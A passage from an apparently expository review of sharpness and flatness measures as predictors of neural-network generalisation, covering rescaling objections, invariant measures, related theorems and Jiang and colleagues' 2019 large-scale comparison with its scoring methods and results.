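They then varied the amount of noise and plotted average-case sharpness against the KL divergence for each network. At the same sharpness, for example 0.05, networks trained on random labels had higher norms than networks trained on true labels. Sharpness and norm together therefore separated the two groups where sharpness alone did not.

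Neyshabur and colleagues also produced minima that generalised to different degrees. Each network was trained to fit the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All of them classified the 10,000 images perfectly, but their test error rose with the number of random labels. Sharpness alone was again a poor predictor of test error. At equal sharpness, the networks with higher test error had higher norms.

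On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and adding more lowered the test error further. The combined measure also fell as the network grew to 128 units, but it could not explain the improvement beyond that.

Two networks with the same norm can differ greatly in sharpness. Neyshabur and colleagues gave the example of a network whose layers interact weakly, so much of one layer's output has little effect on the next. Random changes to the weights can then drown out the small signal that gets through. The researchers proved that a network has limited average-case sharpness if its layers interact strongly enough and its units meet two further conditions, and they confirmed that the conditions held in a trained ten-layer network.

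Jiang and colleagues later based several of their measures on PAC-Bayes bounds. These measures depend mainly on the ratio of the weights' norm to the largest noise or worst-case change that the network tolerates.

### One function, many sharpness values

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh and colleagues raised the more basic objection that the same function can have very different sharpness depending on the weights that represent it. Their argument rescales the weights into and out of a ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, multiplying all the weights into a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing all the weights out of it by 10 cancels the change, so the network computes the same function as before.

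A network with two weights is enough to show the effect on sharpness. Its output for an input x is w₁w₂x, and the only training example has input 1 and target 1. The loss is

½(w₁w₂ − 1)²,

which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. At any such minimum, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂².

- At (1, 1) the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 1 = 2.
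- At (10, 0.1) it is 100 + 0.01, or about 100.

Both networks return x for every input x, so their errors are the same on any test set, but one is 50 times as sharp as the other. At (1,000, 0.001), the eigenvalue is about a million.

The same problem affects worst-case sharpness measured over a finite distance. Within a distance of 0.1 of (1, 1), the loss rises to at most about 0.011. From (10, 0.1), a move of the same distance can set w₂ to zero, which makes the output zero for every input and raises the loss to 0.5. Dinh and colleagues use this construction in their proof for ReLU networks. They shrink one layer until the permitted change can set all its weights to zero, and enlarge the next layer to compensate.

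Dinh and colleagues proved similar results for other definitions of flatness. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and therefore its trace, is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. If flatness means the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, as in one reading of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, every minimum is infinitely flat, because the region extends without limit along rescaled copies of the network. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for Keskar's search in a random subspace, as long as the network's parameterisation stays fixed.

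If the parametrisation can change, the same function can have almost any curvature. Weight normalisation, for example, stores a unit's weights as a direction vector and a separate scale. The length of the direction vector has no effect on the output, so rescaling it can make the curvature with respect to that vector arbitrarily large or small.

### What the objection refutes

The two-weight example refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly. It also shows that the ordinary eigenvalue, trace and box measures can differ greatly between two networks that compute the same function and so have the same test error.

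Adding the norm does not fix this. With a prior centred at zero, the product in the rough calculation above is tr(H) · ‖w‖², which is 2 × 2 = 4 at (1, 1) and about 100 × 100 = 10,000 at (10, 0.1). The PAC-Bayes bound still holds at both points, because an upper limit can be loose and the noisy versions of the two networks do behave differently. But the much looser bound at (10, 0.1) is not evidence of a problem with the function.

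The rescaling objection leaves open whether sharpness correlates with test error among the minima that training finds. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge the evidence that minima which generalise well tend to be flatter. They construct their sharp minima by rescaling a network after training, and training would not necessarily reach them.

In the two-weight example, gradient descent usually won't end at a sharp minimum such as (10, 0.1). With very small steps, it keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, because both squares change at the same rate. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (0.5, 0.4) ends at about (1.02, 0.98), where the largest eigenvalue is still 2.00. To end at (10, 0.1), a run would have to start with one weight of about 10 or more. Even then, a learning rate above 0.02 would make that minimum unstable, by the 2/η rule from the previous section.

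Claim 2 from the introduction can therefore still hold as a tendency among ordinary minima, but a correlation now needs an explanation of why weight scale does not distort it. The rescaling objection is a more serious problem for claim 4, that a sharpness measure can rank networks trained in many different ways. Networks that differ in depth, training algorithm or weight penalty can easily end up with weights of different sizes, and a measure that does not correct for weight size mixes those differences with any real difference in sharpness.

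### How weight size affects batch-size comparisons

Li and colleagues showed that this problem affects plots of the loss in practice. These plots show how the loss changes as the weights move further along a random direction. With batch normalisation, larger weights can compute the same function as smaller ones, but on the plot they appear to lie in a flatter valley.

Li and colleagues' remedy was filter normalisation. A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel in a convolutional layer. They draw a random direction and scale the part belonging to each filter to that filter's length. A filter of length 10 then moves ten times as far as a filter of length 1, so both change by the same proportion.

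On VGG-9, a small image network, flatness in plots without this correction did not consistently correspond to test error. Scaling the direction layer by layer was less accurate than scaling it filter by filter, which suggests that differences in weight size within a layer also matter.

Batch size affects weight size mainly through the number of updates. Li and colleagues found that the weight norm changed at the same pace per update for small and large batches. Small-batch training makes more updates in the same number of epochs, so a penalty on large weights shrinks them further. The small-batch solution can then look sharper on a plot that doesn't correct for weight size, which explains how the penalty reversed the comparison in their experiment.

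The same problem may have affected Keskar's measurements, because the box barely corrects for weight size and the small-batch runs made far more updates. It is unclear how much of the sharpness difference came from this.

### Measures that rescaling does not change

One way to repair sharpness is to measure the change in each weight relative to the weight's size. Kwon and colleagues did this in a 2021 paper on ASAM, a variant of the training method SAM. Their adaptive sharpness, a form of magnitude-aware sharpness, is the largest rise in loss when the vector of relative changes vᵢ/|wᵢ| has at most a given length, where vᵢ is the change in weight wᵢ.

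The two-weight example shows why this works. Increase each weight by 10%:

- (1, 1) becomes (1.1, 1.1), and the product is 1.21.
- (10, 0.1) becomes (11, 0.11), and the product is also 1.21.

The loss is ½ × 0.21² ≈ 0.022 at both points. The two losses are also equal for any other pair of percentage changes, so adaptive sharpness is identical at the two minima. Neyshabur and colleagues had already suggested adding more noise to larger weights.

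This repair covers rescaling but not every change to the weights that preserves the function. Suppose the output is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ times the input, and the target is again 1. The weights u = v = (1, 0) and u = v = (0.71, 0.71) both give the right function, and a rotation takes one to the other. If we multiply each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of its two weights, the largest eigenvalue is 2 at the first solution and 1 at the second. Adaptive sharpness therefore still depends partly on which weights the network uses to compute the function.

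The link to PAC-Bayes bounds also becomes less direct. If the noise is scaled to the size of the trained weights, a prior chosen in advance can't match it exactly, so the KL divergence has extra terms that the simple bound above leaves out.

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021), combines the curvature of one layer with the size of its weights. For a layer with a single weight, it is the curvature times the weight squared; for larger layers, it also includes terms for pairs of units. In the two-weight example, the curvature with respect to w₂ is w₁², so the measure is w₁²w₂² = 1 at every minimum. Their theory connects this measure to the generalisation gap under two main conditions: the training examples must represent the data well, and labels must not change within small neighbourhoods of the layer's inputs. Whether those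 conditions hold depends on what the earlier layers have learned, so flatness alone is again not enough.

A more general approach measures a change to the weights by how much it changes the network's predictions. The Fisher information matrix, G, does this for small changes. Its entries are averages of products of derivatives of the log predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* defines Riemannian sharpness as

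tr(G⁻¹H).

At a minimum of the loss, a smooth change of variables transforms G and H in the same way, so its effects cancel in the trace. In principle, this holds for rotations and other smooth changes as well as rescaling.

But G⁻¹ exists only if every small change to the weights affects the predictions. Rescaling a ReLU network changes its weights without changing any prediction, so G has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse, as Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. One can ignore the directions that have no effect, but in the two-weight example the measure then can't distinguish between minima. If we treat the squared error as the log-likelihood of a Gaussian with variance 1, G equals H at every minimum, so the trace over the remaining direction is always 1. More generally, for a network that fits its training data exactly under this loss, the measure just counts the directions that affect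 its outputs on those data.

The paper's experiments avoid the missing inverse by keeping only the diagonal of G and adding a small constant to it. This version can be computed for any network, but it is no longer exactly invariant to rescaling, as the paper acknowledges. It also behaved much like the ordinary trace when the batch size varied, so it added little information in those runs. On MNIST, both measures were roughly 180 times as high with batches of 512 as with batches of 32, and the ratio between them stayed close to 500.

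The paper also presents a PAC-Bayes bound as proof that low Riemannian sharpness improves generalisation. But sharpness is in the denominator of the printed formula, so the bound decreases as sharpness rises. This contradicts the paper's conclusion, so the bound can't be evidence for it.

### When flat networks generalise

Other recent theorems apply to networks simple enough for researchers to work out what all flat solutions have in common. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error. It covers every solution where the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is at most 2/η, the stability limit for a learning rate η.

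They proved that flatness does imply generalisation in this setting, in that the generalisation gap goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. But the guarantee is weak when the input dimension d is large. The gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2d+2)), and in the worst case no faster than about n^(−2/(d+1)). Even at the faster rate, halving the gap takes about twice as many examples when d = 1 and about 10¹⁵ times as many when d = 100. Solutions with small weights do not have this problem.

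Flat solutions can fail to generalise because of what Liang and colleagues call neural shattering. A ReLU contributes to the average curvature only through the examples that activate it. A unit active on one example in 1,000 can therefore have an outgoing weight about 32 times (√1,000) as large as that of a unit active on every example, and still contribute roughly the same curvature with respect to its incoming weights. In high dimensions, many directions pick out only a few examples, so a network can fit noise using rarely active units with large weights and still count as flat.

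In one of their experiments, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced such units and a mean squared error of about 1.1. Adding a penalty on large weights reduced the error to about 0.06. This fits the PAC-Bayes result that flatness must be combined with a limit on the weights. However, the rates are for inputs spread evenly through a ball. Natural images have far more structure, so the rates can't be taken as predictions for image networks.

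Requiring a network to be as flat as possible can give a stronger result than only requiring it to be flat. In the two-weight example, rescaling can raise the trace without limit but can't lower it below 2, its value at (1, 1). The lowest trace that rescaling can reach therefore depends only on the function. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, apply this idea to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs or certain similar units, with Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input space.

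No rescaling can make a certain class of bad solutions, whose hidden units point in the wrong directions, as flat as the flattest solution. With ReLUs and n training examples, the trace of such a solution, which measures its sharpness, stays at least about √n times the minimum, or 100 times with 10,000 examples. Every solution within a constant factor of the minimum trace provably generalises, provided that the labels contain little noise and the network can represent the true function closely. Solutions that are flat by some looser standard may still generalise badly.

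Flatness does not guarantee generalisation for all data. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found cases where flatness provably implies generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks, and others where some of the flattest possible networks fail to generalise. They concluded that the relationship depends on the data distribution and the architecture. Vardhan and colleagues argue that this does not contradict their own theorem, because the counterexample uses inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, while the theorem concerns Gaussian inputs.

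### Why no bound is tight for every network

Even a better sharpness measure would be limited in what it could guarantee. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that, when networks are overparameterised, no bound that uses only the training set and the trained network can stay close to the true test error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. Overparameterised here means, roughly, that the training set is too small for any algorithm to learn all the functions that the network can represent.

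Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, all equally likely, and a network that can represent any assignment of two labels to them. The network is trained on 500 of the inputs and gets all 500 right. Its predictions on the other 500 might all be correct or all be wrong, depending on the true labels. The training set and the trained network are the same in both cases, so any measure computed from them has the same value. But the error over all inputs is 0% in one case and 50% in the other. A bound based on such a measure must be at least 50% to be valid in both cases, so it is very loose when the error is 0%.

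Their theorem shows that such cases are common across all the distributions a rich class of networks allows. If the class can produce every possible labelling of some set of d inputs and the training set has at most d/2 examples, no estimate can be guaranteed to come within about 12.5 percentage points of the true error. The guarantee fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution they consider.

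Gastpar and colleagues argue that the result covers sharpness measures and PAC-Bayes bounds based on flatness, though they acknowledge that others may classify these bounds differently. Measuring error on held-out data avoids the problem because it uses information from outside the training set.

Using knowledge of the training algorithm helps only partly. They proved that if an algorithm learns a sufficiently rich set of functions well, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. They suggest looking for bounds that hold for particular combinations of algorithm and data.

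The theorem counts all distributions, including many that resemble random labelling, but image classifiers are used on only a small and unusual subset. A sharpness measure could still work well on that subset. Its success would then depend on regularities in the data and the training algorithm, so only experiments on trained networks can show how far that success extends.

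## The 2019 comparison of generalisation measures: design and scoring

Jiang and colleagues at Google trained more than 10,000 networks and computed over 40 generalisation measures on them, in what they describe as the first large-scale study of generalisation in deep networks. They wanted to know which measures rank networks in the same order as the generalisation gap, and whether any of those measures might explain the gap.

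### Weaknesses in the earlier evidence

Researchers who proposed a measure had usually tested it on a few networks, often on toy problems. Many had also varied only one or two training settings, as Keskar and colleagues did with batch size, so the setting itself could have changed both the measure and the generalisation gap. For example, training needs more memory as batch size rises, so memory use would have predicted lower test accuracy in Keskar's experiments as reliably as sharpness did, without being the cause.

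Jiang and colleagues also distrusted comparisons that use different proportions of random labels, because networks trained that way may not resemble ordinary ones.

The 2019 paper considered two alternatives to measuring correlations. One is to judge a measure by the bound it gives on test error, but almost all such bounds were vacuous for realistic networks. The other is to add the measure to the training loss and see whether lowering it improves generalisation. A failure to improve is hard to interpret, because the extra term may have made training harder, or ordinary training may already have been keeping the measure low. The paper therefore used correlation, with many more networks and tighter controls than earlier studies.

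### The networks

All the networks are variants of Network-in-Network, a compact convolutional design. Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings and chose three values for each:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout (chance of switching off a unit during training) | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1 for SGD; 0.0001, 0.00032, 0.001 for the others |
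| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three layers |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Weight decay (penalty on large weights) | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 (0.0003 for RMSProp) |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |

RMSProp, like Adam, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Training every combination on CIFAR-10 requires 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, and each value of each setting appears in 729 of them. Jiang and colleagues repeated these experiments five times and also trained the networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, for a total of over 10,000 networks.

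The largest batch size in the study is half that of Keskar's small batches, so the study can't show whether a measure predicts the large-batch gap.

The 2019 comparison covers a wide range of gradient noise because it varies the learning rate as well as the batch size. With SGD, the noise ratio (learning rate over batch size) at the start of training runs from 0.01/128 to 0.1/32. This fortyfold range is about twice the range between Keskar's two batch sizes at a fixed learning rate.

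### Stopping at the same training loss

Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. They discarded the networks that never reached this level, fewer than 5% of the total. The remaining networks classified over 99% of their training images correctly, so their generalisation gaps almost equalled their test errors.

If every run had stopped after the same number of epochs, the networks that train faster would have fit the training data more closely. Jiang and colleagues found that the training loss could then predict the generalisation gap very well, so a measure could have scored highly just by reflecting that loss. They could have stopped at a fixed training error instead, but training error is noisier during training and can't be used to distinguish networks once it reaches zero.

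The final losses still varied slightly. Computing the loss over the whole training set repeatedly would have taken too long, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it from 100 random batches. The small differences in loss were weakly related to the gap, with a score of 0.149 on the scale from −1 to 1 explained below.

All the networks use batch normalisation, because without it they did not reliably reach such a low loss. As mentioned earlier, Jiang and colleagues merged it into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure. After training, batch normalisation takes a signal wx, subtracts a stored mean m, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned factor g and adds a learned constant b. The result is

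g(wx − m)/s + b = (gw/s)·x + (b − gm/s).

A layer with weight gw/s and constant b − gm/s therefore gives the same output without normalisation. Multiplying w by ten also multiplies s by ten, so the merged weight stays the same.

The study used no data augmentation, since networks trained on randomly altered images often could not reach a loss of 0.01. Such networks also tend to generalise better, so including them would have raised the score of any measure that reflected their higher training loss. The results therefore do not cover networks trained with augmentation, one of the most common ways to improve accuracy.

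### The measures

The simplest measures depend only on the network's design. They include the number of weights and a bound on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. Neither changes with batch size or learning rate, so neither can explain why networks that differ only in those settings have different generalisation gaps.

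A second family uses norms, which describe the size of the weights. Some use the length of the weight vector or its distance from the starting weights. Spectral measures find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, then multiply these factors together. The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1. For the two-weight network in the previous section, this gives w₁²w₂², which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so rescaling does not change it.

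Many norm measures also divide by the square of the margin. The margin on a training example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A few examples may have unusually small margins, so Jiang and colleagues used the 10th percentile over the training set instead of the minimum. They also tested the margin alone, along with other measures computed only from the network's outputs.

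The sharpness family includes the four measures of tolerable change and the PAC-Bayes measures described earlier. Some PAC-Bayes measures use the weights' distance from their initial values instead of the weights' norm.

Optimisation measures describe the training run. Jiang and colleagues counted the updates needed to reach a loss of 0.1 and the further updates needed to reach 0.01. They also measured how much the gradient varied between training examples, after the first epoch and at the end of training.

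Many of these measures come from bounds that are vacuous for the networks in the study. That does not matter for ranking, because multiplying a measure by a constant does not change the order of the networks.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair at a time. Suppose three networks have these values:

| Network | Measure | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% |
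| B | 2 | 5% |
| C | 3 | 4% |

Each pair scores +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap:

- A and B: B has the higher measure and the larger gap, so the score is +1.
- A and C: C has the higher measure and the larger gap, so the score is +1.
- B and C: C has the higher measure but the smaller gap, so the score is −1.

Tau is the average, (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, a measure with a score of τ orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, which is two-thirds in this example. With 2,187 networks there are about 2.4 million pairs.

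Tau ignores the size of a difference. A pair of networks whose gaps differ by 0.1 percentage points counts as much as a pair whose gaps differ by 10, although a test set of 10,000 images only determines the error to within a few tenths of a point. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) note that the study did not filter out this noise, which can significantly distort the scores. Zhang and Louis (*Position*, 2025) point out that large comparisons often check only whether a measure and the gap change in the same direction.

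### Varying one setting at a time

A measure can get a high tau by tracking a single setting. Suppose a measure is lower for deeper networks and orders networks of equal depth at random. In this study, two-thirds of all pairs differed in depth, and deeper networks usually had smaller generalisation gaps. Jiang and colleagues report that such a measure would get a tau of 0.362. Pairs of equal depth contribute nothing on average, so the measure must correctly order about 77% of the pairs that differ in depth. But it contains no information about the effect of any other setting.

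To deal with this, they introduced a second score, Ψ (psi), which compares only networks that differ in one setting:

1. Choose a setting, for example batch size.
2. Take three networks that have batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 but are the same in the other six settings, and compute tau for these three.
3. Do this for all 729 combinations of the other settings and average the results. This gives ψ for batch size.
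4. Repeat the process for the other six settings. Ψ is the average of the seven ψ values.

The depth-only measure has a high ψ for depth and about zero for every other hyperparameter, so its average, Ψ, is low. Jiang and colleagues give this average as 0.11, although their appendix has 0.138 for what appears to be the same measure.

The separate ψ values also show where a measure fails. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives the example of a measure that ranks networks well when the learning rate varies but at random when the batch size varies. Its tau over all the networks could still be high, which would hide the problem with batch size. However, Ψ and ψ are averages, and according to *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), an average Kendall score can hide local ranking failures. The section on stricter comparisons covers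 worst-case scoring.

### The mutual information test

Jiang and colleagues also wanted to test whether a measure itself affects the generalisation gap, or whether a setting changes the measure and the gap separately. They adapted an algorithm that Verma and Pearl published in 1991 for finding causal links in data. The algorithm keeps a link between two variables only if they stay related no matter which other variables are held fixed.

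The test uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Here the quantities are which network in a pair has the higher measure and which has the larger gap. If either network is equally likely to have the larger gap, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Now suppose the measure gives the right order 75% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is

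−0.75 · log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 · log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits,

so the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. The same measure would have a tau of 0.5, so scores on this test look low by comparison.

A measure that is right only 25% of the time also provides 0.19 bits, because anyone who knew this could reverse its predictions. A measure can therefore score well even if it usually falls when the gap rises, so tau or Ψ is needed to show the direction of the relation.

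To hold a setting fixed, Jiang and colleagues grouped the pairs by the values of that setting in both networks. If the setting is depth, for example, one group contains the pairs whose first network has two blocks and whose second has eight. The depth-only measure is higher for the first network in every pair in this group, so it gives no information about which pairs are exceptions to the usual pattern.

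The 2019 study computed the mutual information within each group, averaged it, and divided by the uncertainty about the gap within the groups, which gives a number between 0 and 1. It did this with no settings held fixed, then with each one held fixed, then with each pair, for 29 calculations in all. The lowest result is the measure's score.

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, used a version of this test to rank entries in a contest to design better measures. They considered the test more principled than Ψ, which they provided as an alternative that required less computation. They said the two scores were highly correlated in most cases they had tried.

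### Baselines

A Ψ of 0.3 or a mutual information score of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues scored a "noisy oracle", the true generalisation gap plus random noise. The oracle uses test data, so it is not itself a generalisation measure.

| Standard deviation of noise | Tau | Ψ | Mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
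| 5 percentage points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

A measure that matches the first row ranks these networks about as well as estimates of each network's generalisation gap with a typical error of 2 points. Random numbers score below 0.001 on the mutual information test.

The oracle's Ψ is lower than its tau because networks that differ in only one setting tend to have similar gaps. Noise of 2 points on each gap leaves two gaps in the right order 98% of the time if they differ by 6 points, but only 64% of the time if they differ by 1 point.

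Another baseline uses rules of thumb about the settings themselves. According to these rules, the gap is smaller with smaller batches, more dropout, higher learning rates, deeper or wider networks and more weight decay. The gap should also be smallest with SGD and largest with RMSProp. The table compares the ψ of each rule with that of the 2-point oracle.

| Setting varied | Rule of thumb | Oracle with 2-point noise |
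|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.380 |
| Dropout | 0.969 | 0.657 |
| Learning rate | 0.733 | 0.536 |
| Depth | 0.909 | 0.717 |
| Optimiser | −0.055 | 0.374 |
| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.388 |
| Width | 0.171 | 0.360 |

The rules for dropout and depth were almost always right, while the order of the optimisers had almost no relation to the generalisation gap. Smaller batches usually gave smaller gaps, even between batch sizes of 32 and 128.

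### How far the scores bear on cause

A single score that followed all seven rules of thumb would have a Ψ of 0.59, the average of the middle column. That is higher than the 2-point oracle's Ψ, even though one could compute the score from the list of settings without looking at the trained network. A high Ψ therefore shows that a measure changes with many settings in the same way as the gap does, but not that it captures why those settings matter.

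The mutual information test has a similar weakness, because it holds at most two settings fixed. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that if more than two settings affect both the measure and the gap, the settings that still vary can create a relation between the two. Holding all seven settings fixed would make every measure score zero, because each group would then contain a single pair of networks, with no uncertainty about which has the larger gap.

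The test also assumes that settings affect the gap only by changing some other property of the network. On the competition's forum, a contestant objected that a number computed after training can't cause a network to generalise (rjohnson0186, 2020, *Confusion About Contest Metric*). Jiang replied that the test concerned statistical rather than physical causation, and gave the noisy oracle as an example. Jiang argued that the oracle counts as a statistical cause because, once its value is known, the settings provide no further information about the gap. But the oracle is a copy of the gap with noise added, and changing the copy would not change how well the network generalises.

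Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step towards capturing causal relationships. In the forum discussion, Jiang suggested that once researchers find a good measure, they could try changing it directly to see whether the classifier improves, although some measures may be hard to optimise with gradients.

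## The 2019 comparison of generalisation measures: results

Sharpness measures performed best overall. The measure with the highest Ψ on CIFAR-10 was 1/α′², where α′ is the largest worst-case change to the weights, relative to each weight's size, that keeps training error within 10%. The table compares it with some of the other measures that Jiang and colleagues tested.

| Measure | Tau | Ψ | Mutual information score |
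|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness, 1/α′² | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.023 |
| Sum of Frobenius norms | 0.418 | 0.378 | 0.012 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
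| Oracle with 2-point noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

The worst-case and PAC-Bayes bounds (sharpness-orig and pacbayes-orig in the paper) combine flatness with the length of the weight vector. Apart from logarithmic terms, they are ‖w‖²/α² and ‖w‖²/σ², where α and σ are the unscaled quantities defined earlier. The Frobenius norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

1/α′² beat the 2-point oracle on Ψ but did much worse on tau, ordering 74% of all pairs correctly against the oracle's 86%. Its tau and mutual information score are closer to those of the 5-point oracle, which are 0.438 and 0.050.

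The difference probably arises because the oracle and sharpness misorder different kinds of pairs. The oracle's noise often reverses pairs that differ in only one setting, because their generalisation gaps tend to be similar. Sharpness does better on some of these pairs because it responds fairly consistently to some settings. But when two networks differ in several settings at once, a measure must also reflect the relative sizes of the settings' effects. If sharpness responds strongly to the learning rate and weakly to dropout, it can put such a pair in the wrong order.

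### Results for each setting

The ψ values show which settings each measure handles well.

| Setting varied | 1/α′² | Worst-case bound | Sum of Frobenius norms | Path norm | Spectral bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.542 | 0.440 | 0.252 | −0.262 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | −0.359 | −0.199 | 0.270 | −0.762 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.716 | 0.538 | 0.049 | −0.665 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.913 | 0.934 | −0.908 |
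| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.321 | 0.153 | −0.131 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.591 | 0.731 | 0.338 | −0.073 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.185 | −0.101 | 0.178 | −0.240 |

Every entry in the 1/α′² column is positive, which is true of few measures. Its entries are higher than the 2-point oracle's for batch size, learning rate, depth and weight decay, and lower for dropout, optimiser and width.

The sharpness measures did poorly on dropout, mostly failing to capture how it improves generalisation. More dropout almost always reduced the generalisation gap, so these pairs of networks should have been easy to order, but 1/α′² ordered only about 57% of them correctly. The worst-case bound usually ordered them incorrectly, because it predicted that networks with more dropout would generalise worse.

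Path norm has a respectable Ψ mainly because of depth. Without the depth comparisons, its average falls from 0.311 to 0.207, while the average for 1/α′² falls only from 0.516 to 0.464. Path norm is also unstable. Zhang and Louis found that switching from SGD with momentum to Adam could lower it about a millionfold with little effect on test error.

### Worst case or average, scaled or unscaled

Jiang and colleagues scored all four measures of tolerable change without including the length of the weights. Each cell gives tau, then Ψ.

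| | Same limit for every weight | Limit proportional to each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.303; 0.346 | 0.365; 0.315 |
| Worst-case changes | 0.399; 0.406 | 0.484; 0.516 |

Worst-case sharpness scored higher than average-case sharpness on both tau and Ψ. Scaling the changes to the size of the weights raised both scores for worst-case sharpness, but for average-case sharpness it raised tau and lowered Ψ. Correcting for weight size therefore does not always improve a measure, although there are good theoretical reasons for it.

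The worst-case bound is always higher than the corresponding PAC-Bayes bound, so as a guarantee it is weaker. It still ranked the networks better.

The measure 1/α′² differs in two ways from the one Keskar and colleagues proposed, although Jiang and colleagues describe them as very close. Keskar's box barely adjusts for weight size, so in that respect Keskar's measure is closer to unscaled worst-case sharpness, which has a Ψ of 0.406. Keskar's measure also fixes the size of the weight change rather than the damage it does.

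### Flatness predicts the gap better than the full bound

For the best measure, the flatness term alone predicted the generalisation gap better than the full PAC-Bayes bound did, even though the theory treats flatness as only one part of the bound. The full bound built from α′ had a Ψ of −0.059 when it used the length of the weight vector, and −0.541, the lowest of any measure in the study, when it used the distance from the starting weights.

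The formula suggests why. The main part of the bound is a sum with one term for each weight in the network. For a weight of typical size, with a million weights and a 1% chance of failure, that term is roughly

¼ · ln(76/α′²).

If α′ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the measure 1/α′² quadruples, but this term rises only from about 2.2 to 2.6. Doubling the number of weights doubles the sum. The bound therefore depends mostly on the number of weights, and larger networks in the study usually had smaller generalisation gaps. The bound's ψ values for depth and width, −0.909 and −0.171, are the same as those for the number of weights.

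Network size can't be the whole explanation, because the version that uses the distance from the starting weights has a negative ψ for all seven settings. For the version that uses the length of the weights, ψ is positive for batch size, learning rate, optimiser and weight decay, but −0.514 for dropout.

The simpler bounds show the same pattern less strongly. Multiplying 1/α² by the squared length of the weights changed Ψ from 0.406 to 0.398, and multiplying 1/σ² by it changed Ψ from 0.346 to 0.360. Using the distance from the starting weights instead lowered the two values to 0.248 and 0.066. Neyshabur and colleagues had needed a norm as well as sharpness to separate networks trained on true and random labels, but among these ordinarily trained networks the norm added almost nothing.

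Jiang and colleagues concluded that their experiments confirmed the effectiveness of PAC-Bayes bounds. Some of the bounds were effective in the sense that they correlated with the generalisation gap. But the best predictor was a quantity taken from a bound, and the theorem does not justify using that quantity alone.

### A norm that nearly matches the sharpness bound

The sum of Frobenius norms does not involve sharpness, yet its scores are close to those of the worst-case bound, with a slightly higher tau and a slightly lower Ψ. It also takes far less computation, because it requires no search for damaging changes to the weights.

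The name is a little misleading. For a network with d layers, the measure is

d · (‖W₁‖² · ‖W₂‖² · … · ‖W_d‖²)^(1/d),

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the Frobenius norm of layer i. This is the depth times the geometric mean of the squared norms, or what their sum would be if one rescaled the layers to have equal norms without changing the product. The plain sum of the squared norms, which is the squared length of the whole weight vector, has a Ψ of only 0.052.

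The plain product of the squared norms is also closely related to the formula above. The two rank networks of the same depth identically, so their ψ values differ only for depth, where the product scores −0.909 and the formula scores 0.913. This difference raises Ψ from 0.117 for the product to 0.378 for the formula.

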